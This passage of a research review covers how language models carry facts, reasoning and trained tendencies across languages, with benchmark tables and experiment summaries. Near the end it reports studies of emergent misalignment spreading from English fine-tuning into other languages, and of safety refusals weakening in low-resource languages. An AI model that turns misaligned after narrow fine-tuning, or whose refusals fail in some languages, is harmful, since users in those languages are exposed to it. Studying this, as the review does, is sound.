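Here $\Psi_{copy}$ is the effect on the loss for wrongly copying the word, and $\Psi_{translate}$ is the effect on the loss for translating it correctly. If the sentences lower the copying loss by 0.03 and the translation loss by 0.01, $D$ is −0.02, so they favour copying.

The translated sentences would have favoured copying early in training, mainly through attention in layers 0 to 2, and translation later, mainly through layers 6 to 9. This is possibly because a sentence and its translation often share names and similar spellings, so copying helps predict the second sentence until the model learns a better method. Halving the strength of the early copying parameters in the finished model reduced exact copies from 2,203 to 964 and lowered translation accuracy by less than four percentage points.

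This calculation doesn't show which documents taught the model to copy or translate, because the model never trained on the added sentences. For the real training batches, the researchers report which layers carried the influence on word translation, but not which languages it came from.

### What added translations improve

Adding translations to the training text helps most with translation. In *OPENSEAL*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) continued training OLMo 2 7B on English sentences paired with translations in ten languages used in Southeast Asia. To separate the effect of the translations from that of extra text, they trained another version with unrelated text in the same languages instead of the translations.

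| Test | True translations | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Translation from English (BLEU) | 31.12 | 22.03 |
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 38.04 | 23.19 |
| Recognising paraphrases (% correct) | 64.70 | 62.45 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (% correct) | 45.40 | 46.13 |
| Commonsense cause and effect (% correct) | 70.20 | 69.83 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. The improvement on paraphrases may come from more precise word meanings, since that test often depends on small differences in wording. This would fit the mixed-language experiment, where removing translations mainly harmed word matching.

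*Bridging Linguistic Gaps* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports broader gains from further training Llama 3 8B on both ordinary text and translating sentences. Accuracy on a test of understanding across languages rose by more than five percentage points. But this test gives the question in one language and the possible answers in another, so it rewards the ability to match languages within a prompt. The comparison model also wasn't trained on the extra ordinary text, which may explain some of the gain.

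*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of placing translations together. The researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English documents and their machine translations into French or Swahili. Paired training joined each document and its translation into one sequence, while unpaired training used the same documents separately. The researchers also switched some models from one method to the other after 100 billion tokens and trained them for another 20 billion.

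| Training, 120 billion tokens in total | English–French understanding (%) | English–French translation (BLEU) | English–Swahili understanding (%) | English–Swahili translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 47.74 | 19.25 | 49.38 | 9.07 |
| Paired | 46.18 | 14.23 | 48.07 | 12.28 |
| Paired, then unpaired | 47.79 | 34.03 | 50.11 | 13.18 |
| Unpaired, then paired | 47.59 | 22.34 | 50.11 | 1.54 |

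Paired training alone did not consistently improve understanding. Following it with unpaired training produced the best translations and small gains in understanding. Some of these gains may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, because the models that switched methods restarted with a new learning rate schedule while the others kept their original one. Testing a model that restarted the schedule without switching methods would show how much this mattered.

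The two English–Swahili models that switched methods had the same average score for understanding, but one scored 13.18 BLEU on translation and the other 1.54. So what a model trained on most recently can greatly change its translation score without a similar change in how well it understands each language. This is another reason not to treat poor translation as evidence that a model lacks shared concepts.

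Paired training did teach the models to use a translation when one was available. Huang and colleagues measured how much an English sentence helped the models predict its French translation, and the reverse. The models with some paired training benefited more than the model without it. Blocking attention to the translation in the middle eight layers also raised their loss more. For French, the increase was 0.62 to 0.73 per token, compared with 0.40 for the model without paired training.

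This supports the mechanism that Leino and Tiedemann describe, in which attention draws on the first sentence of a pair to predict the second. But that mechanism works only when both texts are in the model's context. Someone who asks in Korean why ice floats does not include an English translation, so getting better at reading translations in the prompt would not by itself help the model answer from what it learned in English.

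## Does what a model learns in one language show up in its behaviour in others?

Much of what a model learns in one language affects its behaviour in others, but specific facts carry over less reliably than broad tendencies. In early 2025, when the best commercial models answered a question correctly in one language, they could also answer it in another about two thirds of the time. Training a model on English examples to avoid toxic language makes it less toxic in many languages, although the effect is among the weakest in Korean.

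### Facts from a single Wikipedia

Testing whether facts carry over between languages requires facts that a model could have learned in only one. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 Wikipedia articles in each of 12 languages, choosing articles with no equivalent in the other 11. The German Wikipedia, for instance, has an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening of each article. Human annotators checked them and removed questions about science and general knowledge. The final set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

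The overall score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the test language and the language of the original article. The transfer score leaves out questions the model got wrong in the original language. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions based on German articles. If it answers 60 correctly in German and 30 of those 60 correctly in Korean, its overall score for Korean is 30% and its transfer score is 50%.

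| Model | Overall score (%) | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.6 | 17.2 |

Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the differences between them are more informative than the scores. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the 4,608 test questions include the originals, which count as carried over by definition. If the averages include them, a model that carried nothing over would still score about 8%, and OLMo 2's true figure would be nearer 10% than 17%. Even when a language's Wikipedia lacks the relevant article, the fact may still appear in other web text in that language.

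Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters and then levelled off, with a further fivefold increase in size adding only about seven percentage points. The overall score kept rising, mostly because the larger models knew more facts in the original language. In the 2023 study, cross-lingual influence was still growing at 52 billion parameters, but that study used a different family of models and tested only two queries.

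Script made a large difference. Of the facts Gemini 2.0 Pro knew in Portuguese, 23.5% carried over to Japanese, while 100% of those it knew in German carried over to Indonesian, though there were only 16 German questions. Indonesian is unrelated to the European languages in the test but shares their alphabet, and it did as well as they did. If many of the answers are names, a model can write the same tokens in German and Indonesian but needs different ones in Japanese. Some of this transfer may therefore depend more on shared tokens than on shared concepts.

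### Facts planted in the training text

Gaber and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about what a model has read by planting invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They fitted a straight line to the accuracy on each fact in language $A$:

$$\text{acc}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B.$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of documents about the fact in languages A and B, and the share that carries over is $\beta_B/\beta_A$. In their 7-billion-parameter model, that share was 5.9%, so 1,000 documents in language B helped about as much as 59 in language A.

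That is compatible with a transfer score of 65%, although it sounds far worse. Fifty-nine documents may be enough to learn a fact, since accuracy in these experiments rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents, so the first few dozen matter most. A widely reported fact could therefore carry over from English to Korean even if each English document contributes little, but ten English documents about a fact would contribute less than one Korean document.

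Oji and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in their English-to-Persian experiment. They tested 500 facts by asking the model to pick the right answer from five options. Facts about Persian subjects, which are far rarer in English text, carried over at a rate close to guessing, though those about the most frequently mentioned Persian subjects carried over moderately well. Most facts about world-famous subjects still failed to carry over, so frequency in English is not enough to make a fact carry over.

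The apparent transfer was also much lower when the wrong answers for someone born in Iran were other Iranian cities rather than random alternatives. With random alternatives, a model can guess from an Iranian name that the person was born in Iran, so a loose association can be scored as knowledge of a fact.

Cultural knowledge doesn't always transfer equally in both directions between languages. Zhang, Liao and Feng (*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*) studied four non-English-speaking cultures in models that were learning an additional language. Knowledge transferred both ways between English and other languages with plenty of text, and transfer was asymmetric only for languages with little text. In the Wikipedia test, 78.6% of Gemini 2.0 Pro's knowledge in Hindi carried over to other languages, on average, but only 59.6% of its knowledge in other languages carried over to Hindi.

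### Two copies of English

To find out why so little carries over, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. Both copies had the same grammar and were divided into tokens in the same way, but each token had a different number in the second copy. The models therefore couldn't tell from the numbers alone that "ice" in one copy was the same word as "ice" in the other.

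Facts did not carry over. The estimated rate was −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model. These slightly negative values reflect noise. Giving the model the same documents in both copies didn't help (−0.1%). The token vectors of the two copies had a similar structure, and a linear transformation could match them fairly well, but the vectors for corresponding tokens were not close to each other. The earlier example of "ice" and "bread" had the same mismatch.

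The result counts against the idea that a model will merge two languages to save parameters. Two copies of the same language should be the easiest pair to merge, yet these models kept them apart. However, multilingual BERT could transfer tasks between Fake-English and a real language, even though the two shared no characters. The two experiments differ in the type of model, the amount of training and what had to transfer, and no one has established which difference explains the conflicting results. Recalling a fact, such as who sells silver-plated bicycles, may need a more precise match between languages than classifying a sentence does.

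Transfer rose sharply when the researchers forced corresponding tokens to share part of their vectors. It was 8.6% when the tokens shared a fifth of the vector and 82.7% when they shared half. When corresponding tokens started with identical vectors that training could then change, the rate was 78.6%. So the models could use matching vectors for transfer, but training tended to weaken the match.

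With real English and Arabic, the usual remedies did little. Replacing random words with their translations raised the rate from 0.9% under ordinary training to 2.2%, and training the model to give matching passages similar average activations raised it to 2.5%. Using a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one before the model read it worked better, raising the rate to as much as 12.6%. Most of a document's value was still lost, perhaps because Arabic word order and the dictionary's mistakes remained.

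### How a fact gets lost

A model can represent a subject similarly in two languages and still recall a fact about it in only one. In the earlier middle-layer example, an activation has a concept part with a squared length of 4 and a language part with a squared length of 1. Suppose a neuron that helps recall a fact about Tobias Meister has input weights equal to the German activation. Its input is 5 when the question is in German and 4 when it is in Korean. If the neuron is active only when its input exceeds 4.5, it contributes to the German answer but not to the Korean one, even though the two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

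If recall depends on such cues, mentioning the original language should help. In the example, a hint that added three quarters of the German part to the Korean activation would raise the neuron's input to 4.75, enough to activate it. Goldman and colleagues tried such hints with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 64.4% with a general hint to use knowledge from other languages, to 70.0% when the prompt named the source language, and to 75.8% when the prompt gave the article's title. So the model had stored some of the facts it failed to produce without a hint. When the prompt included the relevant text, the score was 96.0%, which shows that the model could nearly always understand the question and express the answer.

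Many failures seem to begin in the middle layers. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) compares questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right in a language other than English with ones it got wrong. In 30 of 33 comparisons, the activations were closer to the English ones when the model succeeded, although only eight of the differences were statistically significant. Many of the comparisons reused the same questions with a different measure of closeness, so the 33 results aren't independent. The paper also reports experiments that insert the English activations, and concludes that mismatches in the middle layers cause most of the wrong answers.

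This is consistent with the failure of Gaber and colleagues' alignment training, which aligned an average over each passage and could have left individual names and words as far apart as before. Similar activations may also be correlated with success without causing it, since a model probably represents familiar subjects better and knows more about them.

Other answers are lost at the last step, when the model puts a result into words. According to *PolyFact* (2026), OLMo 2 often gives the right answer in English when the question is in another language that uses the Latin alphabet. Further training that rewards consistent answers across languages reduces the problem. Some of these errors may be artefacts of scoring, because many companies and people go by the same English name everywhere, and reference databases often list no translation for them.

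### Reasoning from documents in two languages

Reasoning is harder to trace to one language than a fact is, because a model can learn to reason from text in all the languages it is trained on. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) examines what predicts success on mathematics problems in different languages. The amount of text available in a language had the largest effect, and the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages was narrower in larger models and in those that reason before they answer. Models did worse in languages whose structure is further from that of English, but this effect is hard to separate from tokenisation, because tokenisers tend to split words in those languages into more pieces (structural distance and splitting had a correlation of 0.8).

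In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models questions that require information from two documents in different languages. In one example, the model must say which government position was held by a woman identified only by a film role. An English document identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and a French one gives her position, chief of protocol. The researchers removed questions that the models could answer without both documents. Because the documents are in the prompt, the experiment tests whether a model can combine what it reads in two languages, not whether it can recall what it learned in them.

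They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many tokens it shared with the expected answer. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B, by the language of the question.

| Documents | English | French | Russian | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the question's language | 56.1 | 49.0 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 32.3 |
| Only the first in another language | 55.5 | 49.2 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 35.4 |
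| Only the second in another language | 48.6 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 40.2 | 36.1 |
| Both in another language | 48.2 | 44.6 | 41.4 | 40.5 | 40.3 |

Changing the language of the first document, which identifies the person, made almost no difference. Changing the language of the second, which contains the answer, lowered the score for every language except Chinese. Across all the models in the study, the average drop was 0.8 points for the first document and 8.5 for the second. One would expect this if models can pass a person's identity between languages internally but have more trouble finding words in one language and writing them in another. The researchers attribute more of the errors to wrong or imprecise facts than to answers in the wrong language. But a score based on matching tokens also penalises a correct name with an unexpected spelling, and it may work poorly for Chinese, which could explain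 why Chinese questions did best with foreign documents.

The researchers also asked each step as a separate question. When the documents were in different languages, the model failed the first step in a third of the Chinese questions whose final answer it got right, and in 12% of the English ones. The first document still accounted for at least a third of the documents' combined effect on the answer, so the model had not ignored it. Perhaps the model represented the actress well enough to look her up in the second document but could not write her name correctly in Chinese. That would be a small example of a model using a shared concept without being able to produce the matching word.

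The model also failed to combine the steps when everything was in one language. In that case, it had answered both steps correctly for up to 18% of the questions it got wrong, compared with at most 11% when the languages differed. However, mixing languages lowered scores more on longer chains. For English questions, putting some of the documents in other languages lowered the score by 5.3 points with two documents and 9.6 with four.

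### Training a tendency in English

The translated shutdown query suggested that English text can influence how a large model presents itself in Korean and Turkish. A training experiment can test this directly by changing a model's tendency in one language and measuring it in others.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, did this with toxic language. They trained each model on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless English texts, using direct preference optimisation to make the harmless continuation more likely than the toxic one. They then gave each model prompts in 17 languages designed to provoke toxic language, and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

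| Model | Before training (%) | After training in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The effect was probably smaller in the larger models because of the training method. The researchers adjusted all the parameters in the two smallest models, but less than 2% as many in the larger ones. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

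The researchers explain this through individual neurons. A feed-forward neuron has input weights, which determine what text activates it, and output weights, which determine what words it promotes. Using a classifier trained on English comments, they found that 36 of mGPT's 196,608 feed-forward neurons promoted toxic words and were active on the English prompts. Several promoted words for the same subject in many languages, and toxic prompts in other languages activated them too. After the English training, they were less active in every language.

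To check that these neurons contributed to toxicity, the researchers lowered their activity in the original model, without training it. Average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. As the gradient calculation describes, English training could change behaviour in Spanish through these neurons because text in both languages activated them and they promoted toxic words in both.

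The researchers also measured how often mGPT's activations for a sentence could identify its English translation. Toxicity fell more in languages where this worked more often (correlation 0.73). Spanish, German and other relatives of English had the highest identification rates and the largest drops in toxicity. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least training text, so the correlation can't separate the effect of similar representations from that of related grammar or the quantity of data. Suppressing a kind of output may also transfer easily, because a model can avoid Korean insults without writing good Korean. The models' continuations became less fluent after training.

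### Other traits

A trait that requires a model to do something specific may carry over less well. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) describes a model trained to be brief and to reply with Socratic questions. In a test in seven languages, the brevity carried over robustly, but the questions carried over much less reliably. The test used only ten prompts per language, so each reply changes a language's rate by ten percentage points, and the ranking of languages means little.

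*Personality Vector* (2025) provides more direct evidence about Korean. It trained personality traits into a model using English dialogue, then added the resulting parameter change to a Korean model and a Chinese one. Both models' personalities shifted in the intended direction. An influence score estimates whether the parameter change from English text would also change a Korean output. This experiment tested almost the same thing and found that the change from a whole set of training examples did affect Korean outputs.

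Harmful tendencies can spread in the same way. A model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes starts to misbehave in unrelated contexts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tests whether this crosses languages. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text and tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The misbehaviour appeared in all eight languages and was strongest in those whose representations overlapped most with a direction in the model's activations that the researchers associate with misalignment.

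That pattern agrees with the toxicity result, but with so few languages it could have another cause. A small model may write Yoruba too poorly to give a coherent harmful answer, and its representations of Yoruba may also be less similar to its representations of English. Comparing languages that the model writes equally well would help to separate these two explanations.

Safety training also seems to carry over unevenly between languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found only weak connections between prompts in four African languages and the safety-related representations a model had learned in English. The paper stresses that this evidence is correlational. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, a model can keep refusing harmful requests in English while its refusals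 change in other languages.

### One assistant or several

These differences could arise because a model represents its own role differently in each language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris measured this in Qwen3 32B in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). For each of 31 languages, they averaged the model's activations while it answered questions as itself, then subtracted the average while it played roles such as a hacker, a shaman or a soldier. The resulting direction separates the ordinary assistant from the characters it can play. The subtraction also removes the part shared by both averages that makes raw similarities misleading.

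The cosine similarity between this direction in English and in another language averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. It was higher for languages with more text on the web, averaging 0.85 for the best-resourced group, 0.78 for the group that includes Korean, and 0.58 for the least-resourced group.

Measurement noise explains little of the gap for Swahili. Two separate measurements of the English direction had a similarity of 0.969, and two of the Swahili direction had a similarity of 0.886. If the true English and Swahili directions were identical, this much noise would lower their measured similarity only to about $\sqrt{0.969\times0.886}\approx0.93$. Differences in how well the model plays roles in each language may explain more. The model stayed fully in character in 82% of replies in the best-resourced languages and 38% in the least-resourced, though the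 trend remained when the researchers used all the replies.

Chinese is an exception. Its similarity to English was only 0.62, even though Chinese has plenty of text on the web and Qwen's developer is Chinese. The model separated the assistant from other characters more strongly in Chinese than in any other language, but along a different direction from the English one. A language can therefore be well represented without sharing the English version of a trait. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Chinese training may have added something to the assistant's character that English training did not.

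### How another language changes English

Learning another language also influences how a model represents English concepts. *Double Trouble* compares 40 models of 310 million parameters each, some trained only on English and the others on English and one of eight more languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. The comparison covers where 1,000 English concepts lie along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. A wedding dress, for example, might lie closer to red in a model that has also learned Chinese.

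For each contrast, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is the average difference in position over all the concepts $w$ in the set $C$:

$$D=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w\in C}\left|x_w^a\cdot u^a-x_w^b\cdot u^b\right|.$$

Here $x_w$ is the model's representation of the concept and $u$ is the direction from one end of the contrast to the other in the same model. If a wedding dress is at 0.6 in one model and 0.2 in the other, it contributes 0.4. Rotating a model's whole space rotates $x_w$ and $u$ together and leaves their product unchanged, so the measure does not depend on each model's orientation. The researchers subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting point.

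The remainder was positive in all 32 comparisons (eight languages under four conditions). When both models had seen the same amount of English, the median was 0.16 with shared English documents and 0.18 with separate ones. When they had trained for the same total time, the median was 0.53 with shared documents and 0.32 with separate ones. The differences were largest in the middle layers, where many studies also find the most sharing between languages.

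Neither type of comparison completely isolates the effect of the second language. The bilingual model either saw as much English as the English-only model but trained for twice as long, or trained for just as long but saw half as much English. Either difference could change a model's concepts by itself, and comparing English-only models trained for different lengths would show by how much. Different languages moved some concepts towards opposite ends of the same contrast, which is better evidence that the language matters. The study measured representations rather than answers, so it doesn't show that a user would notice any difference.

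In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's first language affects its behaviour in English. They trained small models on one of 15 first languages, added English at various points, and continued training on both. To limit accidental contact between the languages, they filtered out sentences that mixed them, about 48 million in Indonesian alone. They then tested whether the models preferred grammatical English sentences to ungrammatical ones, sometimes after being given a translation in the first language.

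The translation could help or hurt. When English came later in training, the effect depended more on how similar the first language's grammar was to English grammar. Those models also knew English less well and got less help from the translation, while the interference from distant languages persisted. Each language affected the other, but the effect on the dominant language was much weaker. This may partly explain why English, which dominates most training data, seems to influence other languages more than they influence it.

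Issam and colleagues then disabled parts of the models and found that the effect of the translation depended on attention in the late layers, not on the feed-forward layers. A model can use an earlier sentence only through attention, so the design of the test partly explains this result. Still, Grosse and colleagues' scores leave out attention, so they would not capture anything a model's attention layers learned about one language from another.
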